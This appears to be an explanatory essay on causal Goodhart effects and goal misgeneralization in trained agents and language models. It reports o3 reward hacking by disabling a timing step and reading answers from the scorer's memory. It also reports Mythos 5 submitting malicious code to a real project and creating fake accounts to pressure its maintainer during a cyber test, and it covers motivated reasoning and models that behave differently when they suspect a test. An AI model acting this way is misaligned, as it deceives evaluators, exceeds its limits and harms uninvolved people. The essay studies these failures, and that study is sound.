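The dog earns 8 for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for walking in the rain with one. The wrong clothing costs 8 in either weather, and each period spent waiting or pressing the button costs 1. In the simplest version, the pressure is high or low at random in each period, and the weather follows it 90% of the time. A genuine high reading therefore means an 82% chance of sun, and a walk without a coat is worth

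0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12.

If the barometer reads low, the dog's main options are worth the following on average, leaving aside a small discount on later rewards:

| What the dog does after a low reading | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves with a coat | 1.84 |
| Waits for a high reading, then leaves without a coat | 3.12 |
| Presses the button, then leaves without a coat | −1 |

Pressing is the worst of these because the reading no longer carries any information. Sun and rain are equally likely, so the walk is worth nothing on average, and the dog loses 1 because of the delay.

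Ashton trained two algorithms on the task, ten times each. One, DQN, learns from a large store of past experiences. It pressed the button in all ten runs and earned 2.05 on average. The other, A2C, learns only from what its current strategy does. It waited for a high reading in all ten runs and earned 4.15. When Ashton let DQN see the pressure during training, it never pressed the button, and its average rose to 5.39. The pattern was the same in a second version of the task, where the pressure tended to stay the same from one period to the next.

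DQN's stored experiences did not include its earlier actions, so a high reading it had produced itself looked the same as a genuine one. Ashton suspects this is why DQN failed. A learner that treated every high reading as genuine would value pressing the button at 5.12 − 1 = 4.12, which is more than the value of waiting.

This is the clearest case of causal Goodhart in a trained system. DQN picks the action it estimates will earn the most, so the fault was in its estimates, not its goal. Better information also removed the fault, but Ashton compared learners that had different information throughout training, and did not test whether giving the information to a learner that already pressed the button would stop it. The learners that could see the pressure no longer needed the barometer, so they didn't have to learn what the button did. More experience did not substitute for seeing the pressure,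 since DQN had the fault despite having five times as many practice walks as A2C.

### Reward models that favour long answers

Developers can make the same mistake when they train language models. They often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the answers that people prefer tend to be longer, the reward model may score longer answers higher, and the language model can raise its score by padding.

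*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden variable, the user's engagement, that raises both the quality of an answer and its length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of the quality.

A simple version with invented numbers shows why length earns points. Let quality and length each equal engagement plus some independent chance variation, let measured quality equal quality plus an error, and let all four sources of variation be equally large. The best prediction of quality is then

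0.6 × measured quality + 0.2 × length.

Length is useful here because it indicates engagement, and therefore quality that the measure missed. Rewarding length is reasonable as long as the reward model only scores answers that people wrote without regard to its scores. But a language model that adds 10 units of padding gains 2 points without improving the answer, just as the button raises the barometer reading without changing the weather.

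The paper's correction removes the part of the quality measure and of people's preferences that length can predict, and bases the score on what remains. Across 100 repetitions, the corrected reward model gave length a weight of about zero, which was correct because length had no effect on preferences in the simulation.

Tests on real text support the same conclusion. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate the features of an answer that should affect its score from those that should not. When the researchers grouped answers to mathematical problems by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03. Competing reward models were more sensitive to length. However, this test compared existing answers of different lengths. A stricter test would pad a single answer and score it again.

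Other corrections change the training examples. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides earlier work into methods that weaken the influence of irrelevant features and methods that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does both. It generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant feature, so that the reward model learns how much that feature matters. It also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If only one of those answers has bullet points, the reward model learns not to score an irrelevant answer higher for having them.

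In all of this work, the developers play the regulator's role, and better causal information corrects their measure. The language model has not necessarily made a mistake. It may pad its answers out of habit or to get a high score, and these results don't show which, because nobody gave the model that information. Once padding no longer raises the score, further training should discourage it in either case.

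A 2025 workshop paper by Majka and colleagues describes three causal structures in which a learner's proxy can diverge from the true goal. In the first, which is the familiar one, another factor affects both the proxy and the goal, as engagement does in the simulation. They call the second "mirror confounding" and adapt the third, a cascade, from earlier work.

A causal treatment adds something that the usual definitions of Goodhart's law leave out. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimization by keeping only the cases in which the metric *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*. In the strong form of the law, the average value of the goal *G* in those cases,

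E[*G* | *M* > *m*],

falls to its minimum. In the benign form, the metric gradually stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. Keeping the cases with a high metric is selection, though, and padding an answer is an intervention. With the invented numbers above, keeping only the longest answers would leave the developers with better answers than average, whereas lengthening every answer would not improve any of them.

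### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiments on wrong goals, from 2022, used small networks that played simple video games. Langosco and colleagues followed up on the agent that ran past the coin by training other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents go to it much more often in new levels.

The researchers also tested whether the original agent was heading, if not for the coin, for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached it.

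The agent included a critic, which learned to estimate future reward and guided the training of the part that chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. So the agent walked away from the place where its own reward estimate was highest. This counts somewhat against the idea that it was trying to get reward and was only wrong about where to find it. A habit of moving right fits better, though in such a simple agent it's hard to say how a habit this general would differ from a goal.

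In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with all of its training, so its preference for colour over shape must have come from the way such networks learn.

"Keys and Chests" is closer to the human case, because something useful as a means became an end. An agent collected keys in a maze and used each one to open a chest, and only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth having. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The number of chests an agent can open is

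the smaller of (keys collected, chests available),

so with four keys and two chests, the last two keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

Keys cause chests to open, but only up to a point. Their link to reward therefore broke when keys became abundant, as sugar's link to health did when sugar became abundant. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it encountered them more often than rewards.

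### How many exceptions does training need?

Two per cent of training levels was enough for the coin task, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that the share needed depends on the task. The researchers built three mazes and varied the share of training levels in which following the proxy did not achieve the goal. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Mice given standard training went to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A new version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. In the third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

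Rare exceptions can have so little effect because they barely change the average score. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a mouse scores 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce either mouse.

A mouse's regret on a level is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on every level where the cheese has moved. To correct this, the researchers used minimax-regret training, in which a second program searches for the levels with the highest regret and gives the mouse more practice on them. They proved that an ideal version of this training can't produce a mouse that does much worse than the best possible one after the cheese moves.

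The real versions mostly did better than standard training. All of them produced mice that found the cheese when 1% of levels had it away from the corner. The most advanced one could edit levels and knew the best possible score on each. It succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

One version did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. It estimated the best possible score on a level from the best score the agent had achieved there. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low, the regret looked small, and the program underused the levels that the agent needed to practise. The method also relies on developers to reward the right thing in the unusual levels it finds.

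These agents received images or grids and learned about the objective only through rewards, so nobody could have explained it to them. Randomizing the coin's position during training would correct an agent that wanted reward and had a false belief about where the reward was, and it would also replace a liking for the right-hand side with a liking for coins. The experiments show that varied training helps, but they can't show what the same agent would have done if it had understood the objective.

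### Models that cheat and say so

Language models can understand an explanation of what the user wants, but several have cheated on programming and research tasks anyway. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes examples, most of them from OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 wrote code that switched off the step that made the timing accurate, then found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it.

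METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Ignorance of what the user wanted can't easily explain cheating in cases like this one. It may explain the cheating on some other tasks, where o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

For another task, METR added four instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so METR could have missed a moderate improvement. METR also thinks the high-stakes story probably looked contrived to the model.

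In METR's tests, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could read the whole scoring program as on a set where it usually couldn't. We would expect this if knowing how the scorer works helps a system exploit it. But the tasks in the first set may also have been harder, and METR connected the model to its tools differently for the two sets.

It is less clear whether o3 wanted high scores or was acting out of habit. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It had probably learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned rewards. In one set of programming problems, it often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. This looks like a habit from training, but a model that wanted a high score and wrongly guessed that the file existed would have done the same. The human testers were paid more for better scores, yet METR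 knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

### Replaying an attack

A more recent case arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could break into computer networks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had left internet access on and the usual safeguards off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

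In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, but Mythos 5 had described this person as a simulated "persona", so it might have attacked without recognizing that the maintainer was real.

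To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed the run without internet access. They went back to just before the model submitted the code, took its summary of its work so far, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. One copy of the model then continued the task while another program imitated the outside world. They asked other copies directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

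After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits. But the additions did not change its behavior, and it still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 in place.

The researchers then kept the 16 additions and inserted a section telling the model not to attack. It attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though that would still be far too many if the targets were real. This result matters as much as the first, because an explicit prohibition usually stopped the model, although facts that implied the prohibition had not. Developers more often put such limits in the user's request or their own standing instructions than in a summary, and a prohibition might work even better there.

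General requests not to cheat had barely affected o3. The two results are hard to compare because they involve different models and tasks more than a year apart. The wording may matter, since "do not attack" ruled out one specific action, while "do not cheat" left cheating open to interpretation.

### Did Mythos 5 believe what it read?

The replays seem to rule out ignorance, but giving a model a fact doesn't guarantee that it will use the fact when it acts. In some runs Mythos 5 still reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, although its summary stated the opposite. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the computer's clock showed the year 2026, which was the correct year.

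All of these arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, its answer was "simulated" more often as the task went on, though it had received no evidence for this. The researchers think this was probably a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had favoured conclusions that helped a model finish its task, but stress that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

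If they are right, ignorance and a wrong goal are not entirely separate explanations. The model had a false belief, as a mistaken fitness-striver does, but correct information did not remove it, because its goal of completing the task helped produce the belief. In an assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic also found two problems together. Its models showed "biased reasoning", disregarding or misreading evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

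The attack was also a poor way to get the flag if the additions were true, because malicious code in a stranger's project would help only if a computer in the test happened to install it. A model that wanted the flag and fully believed its summary should have seen that this was unlikely. Disbelief in the summary, or a habit of continuing with a plan, therefore explains the replays better than a well-informed pursuit of the flag does.

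Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their behavior was smaller or absent when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

The same team ran a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, with the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back:

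| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the limits |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the limits |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the limits |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the limits |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
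| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the limits |

The last column matters because two models can have the same record for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might attack if someone removed the obstacles. Opus 5.5 apparently held back because it recognised the limits, which would make it a model that acts on what it knows.

But the newer Anthropic models may have improved because they are better at recognizing tests, rather than because they have better goals. They suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs, and models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It might behave differently when it thinks they are real.

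### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies what a system knows about the causes of its proxy while holding its ability and training fixed. Ashton varied this information during training, so the training was not fixed. The AISI team kept the model fixed, but mostly told it whom it would harm. METR told o3 what the user wanted, which o3 already seemed to know.

A suitable experiment could use an invented waterworks. The user wants water that is safe to drink, and the model sees a gauge that measures the water's clarity. One additive slowly kills germs and clears the water, while another clears it immediately but leaves the germs alive. Half of the copies of a model would read a manual that explains what the additives do, and the rest would read a manual of the same length about pipe fittings. The researchers would randomize which additive does what, so that nothing the models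 had learned elsewhere could help them.

They would then need to confirm that the copies had understood the manual. They could ask some copies to predict the number of germs after each additive, and tell others to minimize that number. If the first group predicted correctly and the second chose the slow additive, a lack of ability would not explain a failure by the rest.

Two further messages would help to separate the remaining explanations. One tells the model that nobody will record the gauge reading, and the other forbids the fast additive:

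| Why the model uses the fast additive | It learns that germs survive | It learns that nobody records the reading | It reads that the additive is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants safe water and is ignorant | Stops | Continues | Probably stops |
| It wants clear water for its own sake | Continues | Continues | Stops only if it also cares about rules |
| It wants a high score | Continues if the score depends on the gauge | Stops | Stops if breaking the rule lowers the score |
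| It has a habit of using whatever moves the gauge fastest | Probably continues | Probably continues | Stops if training also gave it a habit of obeying |

The third message is the least useful for telling the four explanations apart, because a prohibition could prevent attacks under any of them. For the same reason, the drop from 25 attacks to 3 doesn't show what Mythos 5's goal was.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the manual cut use of the fast additive from 60% of runs to 40%, researchers would need about 95 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR had 20 runs for each prompt, and the AISI team had 25 for each number of additions. The researchers would also have to check whether the models had guessed the purpose of the test.
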